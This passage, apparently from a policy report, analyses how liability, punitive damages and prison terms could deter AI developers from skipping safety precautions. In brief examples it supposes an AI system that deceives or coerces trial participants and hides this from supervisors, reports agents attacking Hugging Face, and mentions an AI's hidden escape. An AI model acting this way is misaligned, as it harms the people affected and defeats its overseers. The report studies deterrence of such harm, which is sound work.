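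Suppose there are five developers like the one in the running example, each with $100 billion. If one of them caused the $5 trillion catastrophe, all five would lose everything. The precaution would still be worth only $500 million to the firm that has to buy it, but it would now be worth the same to each of its four rivals. Its total value to the industry would be $2.5 billion, which is more than it costs. The rivals could each pay $375 million toward it and still gain.

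Pooled liability therefore depends on rivals finding out that a competitor is skipping a precaution and then persuading or paying it to stop. Friedman expects the companies to agree on outside audits, share safety tools and perhaps set up a mutual insurer, with an exemption from antitrust law if they need one. The companies understand the technology better than any regulator and can act faster.

Experience in the nuclear industry suggests that mutual inspection can work. Nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect one another's plants. According to Trout, the institute once got a utility's chief executive removed by sharing its ignored warnings with the company's board and the federal regulator. But most of those utilities had regional monopolies and lost little by letting other operators inspect them. AI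 developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector who could judge whether a new model was safe would also learn a lot about how to copy it.

A firm might take more risks if its rivals share the bill. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals should pay only after the responsible firm has spent everything it has, so that it has as much to lose as before. Friedman would consider exceptions for a firm whose collapse would itself be dangerous, perhaps because it was close to a safety breakthrough. The rivals' payments could then be loans that the firm had to repay.

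Several problems are harder to solve. Each rival would like the other three to pay for the precaution. Computing power and revenue are easy to measure, but testing models more thoroughly doesn't reduce either, so a formula based on them would reward small developers more than careful ones. If each of the five firms had a 1 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, each would face nearly a 5 percent chance of ruin, mostly from systems it didn't build. Friedman also acknowledges that the rule would have little effect if courts rarely found the first firm liable.

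### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes collecting damages before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused far more, the court would add *punitive damages*, a sum beyond what the victims lost, to cover the larger risk.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in damages.

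Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each victim's share:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for, $2 billion in the example. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total harm of the kind that the company can pay for. EP measures how closely the victim's injury is tied to the larger danger. It is 1 if precautions that halved the risk of such injuries would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would cut that risk by only 10 percent. EA is the average EP over all the injuries. A participant who suffered a hundredth of the total harm CT, and whose EP was average, would receive a hundredth of N, or $20 million.

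The same method would work well in the running example if a smaller accident came first. Without the precaution, the court would charge the firm 1 percent of $5 trillion, or $50 billion, which the firm could pay. With the precaution, the charge would be $25 billion. If a smaller accident were certain, the firm would save $25 billion by spending $2 billion. Even a 6 percent chance of one would be enough to cover the precaution's cost, because the lower charge would save the firm $1.5 billion on average, on top of the $500 million the precaution already saves it. The charge depends only on the expected harm, as does a fine for skipping the precaution.

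If warning accidents were rarer than that, the court could try to compensate with larger awards, but the firm could not pay more than its assets. At a 5 percent chance, the award would have to be 20 times as large, or $1 trillion without the precaution and $500 billion with it. Either award would bankrupt the firm, so the precaution would not reduce what it pays.

Someone also has to estimate the risk. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5 percent, while a tenth put it at 25 percent or more. A jury would have to estimate the risk from a single system, which may be harder. If the victims' expert estimated a 1 percent chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe and the company's expert estimated 1 in 100,000, the award could be $50 billion or $50 million.

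Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate earlier, without the evidence of an actual failure, and that juries only need to be roughly right on average. The first reply is strong, but the second works only for awards the company can pay. Suppose the correct award is $50 billion. If one jury in ten awarded $500 billion and the rest awarded nothing, the average award would be correct, but a firm with $100 billion would pay only $10 billion on average.

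Companies might also prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil designed the formula to discourage this. Total punitive damages depend on N, so a company that only halved its small accidents would owe just as much. But a company that prevented all of them would owe nothing, because nobody would have grounds to sue. Suppose preventing them all cost $500 million, a quarter of the cost of the real precaution against catastrophe. If a small accident were otherwise certain, the company would avoid a $50 billion charge, twice what that precaution would save.

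Weil accepts that the proposal would fail in such a case but sees no strong reason to expect one. Preventing every small accident seems unrealistic for a product with a billion users. It is easier to imagine for systems that a developer uses only internally, where a failure may harm no outsider. The attack on Hugging Face did reach an outsider, though, and is close to the kind of accident Weil has in mind.

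American law would have to change first. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Constitution limits how far those damages can exceed the victims' losses. In the clinical trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the losses. Weil prefers a statute to court decisions because developers need to know about the liability before they build anything. A statute could drop the requirement of recklessness, but the constitutional limit would still apply.

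### Where all three run out

If a catastrophe came without warning, only insurance and pooled liability would matter. In the running example, they would put $520 billion at stake, with $500 billion from the five developers and $20 billion from an insurer. The developers and the insurer would lose no more than that in a worse disaster. Real developers are richer, and a pool that included Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could raise the limit to several trillion dollars, at least at pre-disaster share prices.

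Near-miss damages could work for larger harms than insurance or pooled liability, but only if a smaller accident came first. At a 1 percent risk, the firm could pay the full charge for a potential harm of up to $10 trillion. As the harm rose above that, the precaution would save the firm less. At $20 trillion it would save nothing, because even the reduced risk of half a percent would bring a charge of $100 billion, which is everything the firm has. Beyond that level, a larger potential harm adds no incentive under any of the three schemes, because the insurer and the rivals already stand to lose all they can pay, and a near miss would bankrupt the firm with or without the precaution.

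## When individuals should be punished as well as the firm

The third premise in the argument for prison is that someone who can go to prison controls the risk. So far, this report has mostly treated the firm as a single decision-maker. But its owners hire other people to run it, and the law can punish the firm, those people or both. Economists call the firm or its owners the *principal* and the person acting for them the *agent*. The principal usually can't see how careful the agent is, so it has to use pay and the threat of dismissal to encourage care.

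### When it makes no difference who pays

Under some conditions, fining a firm has the same effect as fining its employees. If the firm and its employees can shift penalties between themselves by contract, only the total penalty matters. Economists call this result the *equivalence principle*, and two articles established it. Newman and Wright (1990), in *Strict Liability in a Principal-Agent Model*, studied strict liability for an owner who hires someone else to do the work, and Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) derived the conditions under which the principle holds.

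Suppose an employee with $1 million in savings could cause an accident that does $500,000 of harm. If the state fines the employee $500,000 after an accident, the employee has a strong reason to be careful and will ask for enough extra pay to cover the risk. If the state fines the firm instead, the firm can require the employee by contract to reimburse it, but must then offer the same extra pay. Either way, the employee loses $500,000 after an accident, and the firm bears the expected cost through wages.

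Chun and Kim (2021), in *Vicarious Liability Under a Strict Liability Rule*, later strengthened Newman and Wright's finding that strict liability can produce the best outcome for society. But the equivalence principle fails when the employee can't afford the penalty. Garoupa (2000), in *Corporate Criminal Law and Organization Incentives*, showed that the firm must then be liable for whatever the manager can't pay. Very few employees could pay for a serious industrial accident, so the principle rarely applies to such accidents. Punishing individuals makes sense if the state can threaten them with a penalty the firm can't impose.

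### An employee with too little to lose

*Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) illustrates this with an employee who has a 4 percent chance of causing $500,000 of harm. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 and cuts the chance to 1 percent. Expected harm falls from $20,000 to $5,000, so care is well worth its cost.

The firm is strictly liable and can pay for the harm. To attract a careful employee, it must offer pay that averages $30,000 after the cost of care. Its harshest penalty for an accident is withholding the year's wages, so to maintain that average it would have to pay $32,323 in a year without an accident. But carelessness raises the chance of losing those wages by only 3 percentage points, an average loss of $970. Carelessness also saves the employee $2,000, so the threat of losing a year's wages isn't enough to make the employee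 take care.

If the state could fine the employee another $100,000, carelessness would cost the employee about $4,000 on average, and the employee would take care. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can collect money that the firm can't, because people who don't pay a criminal fine may go to jail. That threat gives an offender a strong reason to borrow from friends and relatives, whereas someone who loses a civil lawsuit may hide their assets.

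The firm should then owe $400,000 instead of $500,000, because it already pays the employee an extra $1,000 a year on average to accept the risk of the fine. If it still owed the full $500,000, its costs would be $38,000 per employee, while the cost to society, including the expected harm, is $37,000. Its prices would be too high and customers would buy too little. The firm would still prefer that employees face the fine, because careless employees would cost it $50,000 each.

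This problem can arise even when employees aren't poor. In another of the article's examples, an employee whose work is worth $50,000 could cause $1 million of harm. The employee would need $939,000 in assets that the firm could seize for the firm's penalties to induce enough care. Polinsky and Shavell also mention the captain of a supertanker, who can cause a spill that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Charging the firm more than the harm usually wouldn't help, because the firm already wants its employees to be careful but can't threaten them with a large enough penalty.

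### What prison adds

Even the state can't fine an employee more than the employee can pay. Polinsky and Shavell found that the state should add prison if the extra care it produces is enough to justify its burden on society.

Suppose the employee in the first example cannot pay a fine, but considers a year in prison as bad as losing $50,000. The state spends $40,000 a year on each prisoner. A one-year sentence after every accident would make the employee careful. A careful employee would still have a 1 percent chance of going to prison, which would cost society $900 on average, counting the prisoner's suffering. Care would reduce expected harm by $15,000 and cost $2,000, saving society $13,000 before the cost of prison is subtracted. The sentence would be worth using unless it cost society more than $1.3 million each time.

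In general, the firm should owe the harm plus the social cost of imprisonment, minus the employee's fine and the money equivalent of the prison term. Here that comes to $500,000 + $90,000 − $50,000, or $540,000. The $50,000 comes off because the firm already pays for the employee's risk of prison through higher wages. In this example, sending the employee to prison therefore raises the firm's bill by the $40,000 that the state spends on the prisoner.

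Polinsky and Shavell recommend judging employees by negligence and firms by strict liability. A careful employee then faces no penalty, so a smaller penalty is enough to induce care. If both the loss of wages and the fine depended on a finding of carelessness, a fine of $18,000 would be enough, compared with $34,000 under strict liability. Prison would also burden society very little, because the state would rarely have to use it. Wrongful convictions weaken this argument, since careful employees may still fear prison.

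The firm should remain strictly liable for the full $500,000 so that its prices include the harm that happens despite proper care. This applies to a firm that can pay, but a firm with too few assets may take more care under a negligence rule.

### Paying people to be careful

A firm can also give an employee more to lose by paying above the market rate. *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* (Shavell, 1997) gives the example of a nuclear plant operator who could earn $50,000 elsewhere. The company might pay $70,000 if the operator's fear of losing the better-paid job reduced the company's expected liability by more than $20,000.

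The company may still pay the operator too little. Higher wages cost the company money, but society loses nothing when that money moves to the operator, so a salary of $120,000 might be best for safety. But high wages also raise the price of electricity above its true cost to society. Shavell concluded that the best level of damages could be higher or lower than the harm, but considered this mainly a theoretical point. The state would need to know a great deal to set damages this way, and it could improve employees' behavior directly by punishing them.

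Higher pay wouldn't solve the problem in the $500,000 example. The firm would have to offer about $66,700 in a year without an accident. This would raise average pay from $30,000 to $66,000 but save only $15,000 in expected liability, so the firm would rather keep careless employees. With a one-year prison sentence after every accident, average pay would have to rise by only about $2,500, including the $2,000 cost of care.

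### When the firm can't pay either

In all these examples the firm can pay for the harm, so it wants its employees to take care, and the personal penalty helps it get them to do so. The argument for prison concerns firms that can't pay for the harm and may not want their employees to take care at all. Polinsky and Shavell don't work out that case, so the figures below are a new calculation based on their example.

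Suppose the firm has only $50,000, a tenth of the harm an accident would cause. Without a personal penalty, a careful employee would cost the firm $2,000 more in wages than a careless one and save it only $1,500 in expected liability, so it would prefer the careless one. But if employees face a personal penalty after an accident, the firm has to pay them for that risk, which is four times as high for careless employees.

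Once the personal penalty is worth more than about $16,700, the firm prefers care. At that point the firm and the employee together have about $66,700 to lose, so a 3-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth $2,000 to them. But the firm still can't get that care unless the employee alone has about $66,700 to lose. Wages provide a little less than half of that, so the personal penalty has to provide the other $34,000.

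| Money equivalent of the personal penalty | Does the firm want care? | Does the employee take care? |
|---|---|---|
| Less than about $16,700 | No | No |
| About $16,700 to $34,000 | Yes | No |
| More than about $34,000 | Yes | Yes |

If a year in prison is as bad as losing $50,000, a sentence of a little over eight months is enough to deter. No fine on the firm could do this, because the firm has nothing more to lose. This supports using prison when a firm cannot pay a large enough fine, at least where taking care costs little compared with what one person has to lose.

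### Should the firm pay all the fines?

Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, concludes that if an agent may be unable to pay, a regulator who wants as few accidents as possible should impose the whole fine on the principal. This seems to be a reason not to punish individuals as well as the firm.

In Pommey's model, the regulator divides a fine between the principal and the agent, and the total can't exceed the harm. Nobody knows how much money the agent will have until after an accident, and the principal doesn't have to ensure that the agent can pay. Suppose the fine is $500,000 and the agent turns out to have $100,000. If the regulator charges the principal everything, the pair lose $500,000. If it charges each of them half, the agent can pay only $100,000 of the $250,000, so the pair lose $350,000 and the principal has less reason to pay for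 care. Moving more of the fine onto the agent never makes the firm more careful, and over most of the range it makes the firm less careful.

This result is compatible with Polinsky and Shavell's support for fining employees, because they assume the state can take money from employees that the firm can't. They also found that fining employees doesn't help when the state can take no more than the firm could. In Pommey's model, the regulator and the principal compete for the same money, and the regulator collects first. Garoupa likewise found that a state fine that takes everything a manager owns leaves the firm with no financial penalty to threaten.

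Pommey considers only money penalties. An agent who can't pay a fine can still serve a prison sentence, and the sentence doesn't have to replace any of the firm's fine. The firm can owe $500,000 while the agent also faces prison, which gives them more to lose together, whereas moving part of the fine to the agent left them with less to lose. Pommey's result is a good reason to keep the firm's fine as high as possible, but it isn't an argument against adding prison for the agent.

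The result also depends on the principal being able to pay. Pommey notes that if the principal can't, fining the agent too may increase what the regulator collects. A principal that faces the whole fine may give up a worthwhile business. If the agent has most of the bargaining power, as a celebrated founder might, making the principal pay the whole fine can lead to too much care, because the agent negotiates very high pay for avoiding accidents.

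When two partners share responsibility for safety, Pommey recommends splitting the liability between them nearly equally. If the regulator charged one partner almost everything, the partners could leave the firm's profits with the other. When care costs both partners the same, the richer one should pay somewhat more. If one expects to have $100,000 more than the other and the harm is $500,000, the split should be 60 to 40. For a firm run by two founders, this advice is more relevant than the advice to charge only the principal.

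### Indemnities, insurance and hazard pay

A company can protect its managers from damages and fines by promising to reimburse them (an *indemnity*) or by buying insurance for them. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, observed that well-funded companies invariably protected their managers in one of these ways. A manager's personal liability therefore mattered mainly when the company had too little money. In some cases the law blocks indemnities for managers' own misconduct, so that the managers bear the penalty themselves.

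Polinsky and Shavell would allow indemnities and insurance as long as the penalties on the firm and the employee add up to the harm. The firm then has to pay for any harm the employee doesn't, so it will weigh the employee's peace of mind against the resulting drop in the employee's care. In their main example, if the firm fully reimbursed its employees for the $100,000 fine, they would be careless and the firm's costs would be much higher.

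A firm that can't pay for the harm has different incentives. Suppose the firm with $50,000 employs someone who faces a $40,000 fine after an accident. Without an indemnity, the employee takes care, and the firm's average cost is $32,900. If the firm promises to reimburse the fine, and the employee can collect before the victims do, the employee stops taking care. The firm's average cost falls to $32,000, because it loses its $50,000 after an accident whoever receives the money. The reimbursement comes out of the money the victims would have received. If a legislature imposes personal fines on managers of such firms, it should forbid indemnities, or at least make managers collect after the victims.

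Nobody can serve a manager's sentence for them, but a company can pay them for taking the risk. Extra pay that doesn't depend on a conviction leaves prison just as unpleasant, so the manager still has a reason to be careful. In the $100,000 example, it slightly strengthens that reason, because the employee loses the extra pay after an accident along with the rest of the year's wages. A payment made only after a conviction is much more harmful, because it compensates the manager for the penalty that is supposed to deter them.

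Hazard pay is a bigger problem when the owners can see what precautions a manager takes. The board of an AI company might not know whether an executive read every test report, but it would notice $2 billion of safety spending. The board could offer a high salary to someone willing to run the company without that spending, and dismiss anyone who insisted on it.

In the running example, the firm has $100 billion but would need $400 billion at stake for the precaution to be worth buying. The executive would have to value avoiding prison at the other $300 billion, far more than almost anyone owns. So unlike in the $50,000 example, the threat of prison after a catastrophe can't make the precaution worth buying for the firm. It can only make the executive buy it against the owners' financial interests. An executive without shares has little to lose from doing so except the job, but one with a large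 stake would also be giving up their own money.

The owners could probably afford to pay the executive to skip the precaution. Suppose a 20-year sentence is as bad for the executive as losing $1 billion, and a court would impose it after any catastrophe if the firm had skipped the precaution. Skipping it would give the executive a 1 percent chance of that sentence, so an extra $10 million in pay would compensate for the risk. The firm would save an average of $1.5 billion, because the precaution costs $2 billion and would reduce expected losses by $500 million.

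If skipping the precaution were an offence whether or not a catastrophe followed, such an arrangement would cost much more. If the state had an even chance of convicting the executive, the compensation would be $500 million. If it had the same chance of convicting each of four people who took part in the decision, including directors, the total would be $2 billion, more than the firm would save. But a state that could detect the omission half the time could also deter the firm with a fine of a little over $3 billion, which the firm could easily pay, so prison would add little.

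These figures are based on the assumption that enough money can make prison acceptable. Some people would refuse any sum for a 50% chance of 20 years in prison, and courts wouldn't enforce an explicit agreement to pay someone for committing a crime. Even so, a company needs only one qualified person willing to take the job, perhaps because they think the danger is exaggerated. Prison is therefore more promising for choices that owners and inspectors can't easily see, such as whether an executive follows up a warning or tells the board about a failed test.

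### Who takes the blame

The person prosecutors can convict may not be the one who created the danger. In *No Soul to Damn*, Coffee (1981) argued that most corporate crime happened at lower and middle levels of management, often because of pressure from above. Headquarters demanded a 15 percent increase in profit and left a division manager to work out how to achieve it. Senior executives could punish a manager who missed the target without ordering anyone to break the law.

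Coffee gives the example of a manager who can secure an important foreign arms sale only by paying a bribe. The manager thinks a conviction would be three times as bad as losing the job. The chance of conviction is 25 percent if the manager pays, and the chance of dismissal is 75 percent if the manager refuses. The two expected penalties are equal, so a slightly higher risk of dismissal would make the bribe worthwhile to the manager. A safety manager at an AI company who expects to be dismissed for delaying a release could be in a similar position.

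Coffee wanted to punish both the firm and the individual. If the law punished only individuals, large firms could treat middle managers as replaceable scapegoats and keep up the pressure on managers. Punishing only the firm would often lead to what Coffee called the *deterrence trap*, in which a fine large enough to deter is more than the firm can pay. Prosecutors can also use the same evidence against both, and defendants have a reason to testify against each other in return for lighter sentences.

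Some economists thought a large enough fine on the firm would suffice, because the firm would then discipline its own staff. Coffee replied that the firm has little reason to tighten its controls if it expects to profit from the offence even after paying the penalty. It may dismiss an employee who gets caught, but it will regard that person as unlucky.

The case for punishing both is weaker when the harm would bankrupt the firm. Coffee expected penalties on the firm to make it stop pressing its managers to take risks. In the running example, the firm already stands to lose everything and still prefers to skip the precaution, so its leaders may keep pressing their staff however large the fine. Imprisoning a test engineer wouldn't stop that pressure, so the threat of prison has to apply to the leaders.

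Punishing individuals is difficult in practice. *Crime and the Corporation* (Coffee 2022) describes a junior manager who pays bribes abroad while senior executives suspect it and do nothing. Prosecutors can charge the company and the junior manager, but probably none of the executives, because they neither authorized the payments nor encouraged them. The executives have a reason not to ask questions, since they are safer from prosecution if they don't know about the bribes.

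Coffee still considers corporate liability essential because it gives a company a reason to watch its employees and hand over the people responsible for crimes. But Jennifer Arlen pointed out in 1994 that liability can instead discourage this. As Kraakman explains, a firm that investigates its staff may find evidence that leads to its own conviction. Arlen and Kraakman later suggested reducing the penalty for firms that investigate and report misconduct. Coffee would offer leniency only for actions that help deter crime. But a company already bankrupted by an AI catastrophe would gain little from leniency, so prosecutors would have to rely more on its records and on individual witnesses.

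Coffee rejects criminal liability for senior managers who were merely negligent, because it would come too close to punishing them for what others did. This objection is a serious problem for Polinsky and Shavell's recommendation to judge individuals by negligence. It is weaker when executives make the dangerous decision themselves, such as by refusing to pay for a necessary precaution, because they would then be punished for their own acts.

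As an alternative, Coffee proposes withholding bonuses and other incentive pay from senior managers as a group while a convicted company is on probation. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove which of them knew about the crime. The penalty could encourage executives to ask more questions after a relatively small offence, such as concealing a failed safety test. But it would add very little deterrence against a catastrophe that would make the company's shares worthless anyway.

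Coffee's data also suggest that governments rarely fine companies anywhere near as much as they could. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, found that fines on public companies between 2001 and 2012 averaged only 0.04 percent of their market value. The same percentage of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation would be $500 million.

### Who controls the risk at an AI company

A frontier AI company usually depends on a few very expensive models, unlike the companies that Coffee described in 1981, which had many divisions selling unrelated products. Its senior leaders probably approve each new model's training budget and release date, so it should be easier to connect them to those decisions than to a bribe in a distant sales office.

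Other dangers come from decisions made much lower in the company. An engineer might give an agent too much access to the internet, a test team might miss a warning sign, and someone else might turn off an alarm that keeps going off by mistake. Each choice could look reasonable on its own. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, so its leaders could hardly have ordered a halt on the first day. They could have decided earlier how much to spend on monitoring, but a court would have to judge whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack.

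A law could make responsibility clearer by requiring each developer to name a senior person who must approve major training runs and releases. That person would need the power to delay a model, enough money for testing, and direct access to the results. Otherwise, the company could name someone with no real control and let that person take the blame. Employees who deliberately hid test results from the named person should themselves be liable.

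Directors may share control. If a chief executive delays a release and the board threatens dismissal unless the release goes ahead, the directors have helped to decide how much risk the company takes. The same is true of a parent company that refuses to fund its subsidiary's safety work. A law that imprisoned only the chief executive would leave directors and parent companies free to replace a cautious chief executive with one who will take more risk.

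The prison terms in the Sanders–Casar bill could apply to engineers as well as executives. One advantage of threatening engineers is that a company can't build a forbidden system if enough of its staff refuse to work on it. But when the offense is carelessness on a lawful project, the case for imprisoning the people who set the budget and the deadline is much stronger than the case for imprisoning an engineer who had no power to change either.

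## How much deterrence a prison term can supply

The threat of prison deters an executive only if it outweighs what the executive gains by taking the risk. The earlier calculations valued every year in prison equally, so someone who would pay $50 million to avoid one year would consider a 20-year sentence as bad as losing $1 billion. A 20-year sentence probably deters less than a $1 billion loss would, because its last year is two decades away.

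### Why later years count for less

Polinsky and Shavell (1999), in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, considered how the pain of prison grows with the length of a sentence. Doubling a sentence doubles the pain if every year is equally bad. It more than doubles the pain if prison becomes harder to bear as time passes, and less than doubles it if the prisoner gets used to prison or suffers most of the damage at the start.

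Polinsky and Shavell thought white-collar offenders probably suffer most at the start of a prison term, because the stigma and lost earning power depend little on its length. In one of their examples, the first year is as bad as losing 200 and each later year is as bad as losing 10. A 5-year sentence comes to 240 and a 20-year sentence to 390, so quadrupling the sentence makes it only 63 percent worse. In a numerical example, the best policy for such offenders included a one-year sentence, although the law allowed 30 years.

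Even if every year is equally unpleasant, people usually give less weight to what happens later, which economists call *discounting*. If each year in prison is as bad as losing c, and a person discounts the future at a rate r, a sentence of s years is as bad as losing

d(s) = c + c/(1 + r) + c/(1 + r)² + … + c/(1 + r)^(s − 1)

At a discount rate of 10 percent, the first year of a sentence counts in full, the second counts for 91 percent and the twentieth for 16 percent. For the executive who would pay $50 million to avoid a year in prison, 5 years is as bad as losing $208 million, 20 years $468 million, and 40 years $538 million. The second 20 years add only 15 percent to the threat, and no sentence could be worse than losing $550 million.

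The best evidence on how heavily offenders discount comes from Italy, where parliament passed a collective pardon in July 2006 to relieve overcrowded prisons. It freed more than 20,000 inmates who had less than three years left to serve. Those who committed another crime generally had to serve the pardoned time on top of the new sentence. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face different penalties for the same new crime if they had entered prison on different dates.

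Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2016), in *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence*, measured how reoffending fell as the threatened sentence grew. They estimated that the average released inmate had an annual discount factor of 0.74, which is a discount rate of about 35 percent. At that rate, doubling a 10-year sentence makes it only 5 percent worse. But the factor for the most educated inmates was 0.99, so they hardly discounted the future.

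| Discount rate | 5 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 percent (average Italian inmate) | $150 million | $192 million | $192 million |
| 10 percent | $208 million | $468 million | $538 million |
| 1 percent (most educated inmates) | $245 million | $910 million | $1,655 million |

The head of an AI company probably resembles the educated inmates more than the average one. But only 3 percent of the people in the Italian data had completed secondary school, so the estimate for the educated may rest on few cases. Other evidence comes from people even less like executives. Lee and McCrary (2009), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, studied young people in Florida and found that offending barely fell when they turned 18, even though penalties rise sharply at that age. They concluded that a 10 percent longer sentence would reduce youth offending by at most 1.3 percent. That is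 a good reason to doubt long sentences for teenagers, but it is weak evidence about a chief executive who plans data centers years ahead.

An executive also discounts a prison term for the delay before it begins. If a catastrophe happens five years after the decision that caused it, and the trial and appeals take another three, then, again at a 10 percent discount rate, a 20-year sentence is as bad as losing $218 million at the time of the decision.

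For someone who discounts at that rate, a 45 percent chance of 5 years in prison deters as much as a 20 percent chance of 20 years. Polinsky and Shavell favored shorter sentences and a higher chance of conviction for such offenders, partly because long sentences are expensive for the state. That expense matters little when the harm is this large, but shorter sentences for lesser offences also leave room to punish worse ones more heavily.

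### When the penalty stops rising

Life in prison is the longest sentence a court can give. If a legislature sets a life sentence for recklessly causing $10 billion of harm, it cannot set a longer one for causing $5 trillion, which is 500 times as much. The maximum is lower for older offenders, because any sentence over 25 years is a life sentence for a 60-year-old who will live to 85.

A legislature could distinguish the two offences by setting 20 years for the first and life for the second, but discounting shrinks the difference. At a 10 percent annual discount rate, 20 years has 85 percent of the deterrent force of a sentence that never ends, so the penalty for the larger harm could be at most 17 percent worse than the penalty for the smaller one.

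The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that if two crimes do different amounts of harm but carry the same punishment, nothing deters people from the greater crime when it brings a larger gain. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, Stigler (1974) gave the example of a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 and so might as well steal $5,000. Stigler called the incentive to commit the lesser crime *marginal deterrence*.

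American laws that give very long sentences to repeat offenders offer some evidence that this happens. *I'd rather be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* (Iyengar) estimated that California's "three strikes" law reduced participation in crime by 20 percent among people who already had one strike. But the law also made the penalties for minor and serious crimes more alike, and Iyengar found that some of those who still offended turned to more violent crimes. *Lethal effects of three strikes* (Marvell and Moody, 2001) linked such laws to an increase in homicides, perhaps because offenders facing such sentences killed victims or witnesses to avoid capture. Most states apply these laws to relatively few criminals, though, so any effect on homicide is hard to measure.

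### What a lighter penalty costs

Marginal deterrence follows automatically when offenders can pay for all the harm they do. Polinsky and Shavell's 2005 survey gives the example of a polluter whose expected fine rises from $100 to $500 if it dumps five gallons of waste instead of one. Each extra gallon adds as much to the expected fine as it does to the harm. Once the harm exceeds the polluter's wealth, the state has to lower the penalty for the lesser harm to keep it below the penalty for the greater one.

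Suppose that a life sentence is as bad as losing $550 million for any AI company leader, and that courts convict every offender. One leader could gain either $600 million from a release that will do $10 billion of harm or $700 million from a release that will do $5 trillion. If both carry a life sentence, the leader prefers the more harmful release, because its net gain is $150 million instead of $50 million. If the less harmful release carried just under 14 years, a sentence as bad as losing $400 million, the leader would choose it for a net gain of $200 million.

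The shorter sentence also fails to deter some people whom a life sentence would have stopped. Suppose a second leader could gain $450 million from the lesser release or $500 million from the worse one, and would commit neither if both carried a life sentence. If the lesser release carries the shorter sentence, this leader goes ahead with it. Each leader of the first kind who switches to the lesser release saves society nearly $5 trillion, while each additional lesser release costs it about $10 billion. The shorter sentence therefore reduces society's total losses unless leaders of the second kind outnumber those of the first by more than about 500 to one.

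Economists disagree about how generally penalties should rise with harm. *Criminal choice, nonmonetary sanctions and marginal deterrence* (Wilde, 1992) sets out a puzzle that follows from Becker's work. If catching criminals is expensive, the cheapest policy seems to be the heaviest possible penalty for every crime, with very little effort to catch anyone. In a 1989 draft, Wilde found that even a model with several crimes to choose from justifies heavier penalties for more harmful crimes only in special cases, and only if the state's efforts against different crimes share costs.

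Shavell (1989), in *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, found that the best penalties depend on how the state detects offences. If the same general effort gives it an equal chance of detecting every offence, penalties may need to rise more steeply when people can choose among harmful acts. If it can direct effort at each offence separately, the best penalties are equal, and the state can discourage the worse act by looking harder for it, for example by assigning more detectives to a kidnapping that ends in murder.

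Both situations could arise in AI. Inspectors inside a company might discover a skipped test and a hidden escape in the same visit, so the law should punish the escape much more heavily. A catastrophe would prompt its own enormous investigation, making conviction more likely than after a small accident even if the sentence is the same.

Mookherjee and Png (1994) concluded in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* that, for offences the state monitors equally, penalties for the least harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm, and some very minor acts should be legal. For the most harmful acts, penalties may rise faster or more slowly than the harm, depending on the cost of monitoring people and the cost of prosecuting and punishing them. For AI, this suggests that small, quickly corrected faults should carry no criminal penalty.

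American states punish more serious crimes with longer sentences. In *Marginal deterrence at work*, Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2019) compared the sentences of prison inmates who had committed crimes between 1953 and 2003, and found that the average sentence for first-degree murder was 30 times as long as that for attempted trespassing. Sentences for the same type of crime were at least 19 percent longer in states with the death penalty, and rose more steeply with the severity of the crime. This fits the theory that a harsher maximum penalty gives a legislature more room to vary the penalties for lesser crimes. It doesn't establish that varying them reduces harm, because Crinò and colleagues studied how states punish crime rather than how criminals respond.

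### A developer with nothing more to lose

An AI company could face this problem after a first accident. Suppose its system has caused $10 billion of damage through carelessness punishable by 20 years in prison, and nobody outside the company has traced the damage to it. Engineers then warn the chief executive that the model, which is still running, could do far more damage. The executive can report it and shut it down, or say nothing and keep it running.

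An executive who reports what happened would certainly be convicted. If the executive says nothing, investigators have a 60 percent chance of working it out. The model has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, after which conviction would be certain. A silent executive therefore has a 62 percent chance of going to prison, and the sentence is the same either way. At a 10 percent discount rate, keeping the dangerous model running spares the executive an expected $178 million.

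A second 20-year term for the catastrophe would barely change this. It would start after the first ended, so it would add only $70 million to the penalty, or $3.5 million on average at a 5 percent risk.

A lighter sentence for people who report themselves would work much better. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate this with a $1,000 fine that offenders have a 10 percent chance of paying. A $99 fine for those who confess would lead offenders to report themselves and hardly weaken deterrence, because they already expected to pay $100 on average. Early reports can also limit the damage, as when a company reveals a toxic leak in time to contain it.

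For the AI executive, the matching offer is a sentence of slightly less than eight years, well below 62 percent of 20 years, because the executive gives the early years the most weight. If whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 90 percent, the executive would be willing to report even in return for a sentence of more than 15 years, so better detection would let the state be less lenient.

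Legislators have to put this offer into law before the accident, in terms an executive can rely on. The Sanders–Casar bill sets a maximum of 20 years, so a judge could give a shorter sentence to a developer who stopped and confessed. But a developer deciding within hours whether to call the authorities could not count on a shorter sentence. A guaranteed reduction in sentence would be more useful than a higher maximum.

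### Removing the person or the license

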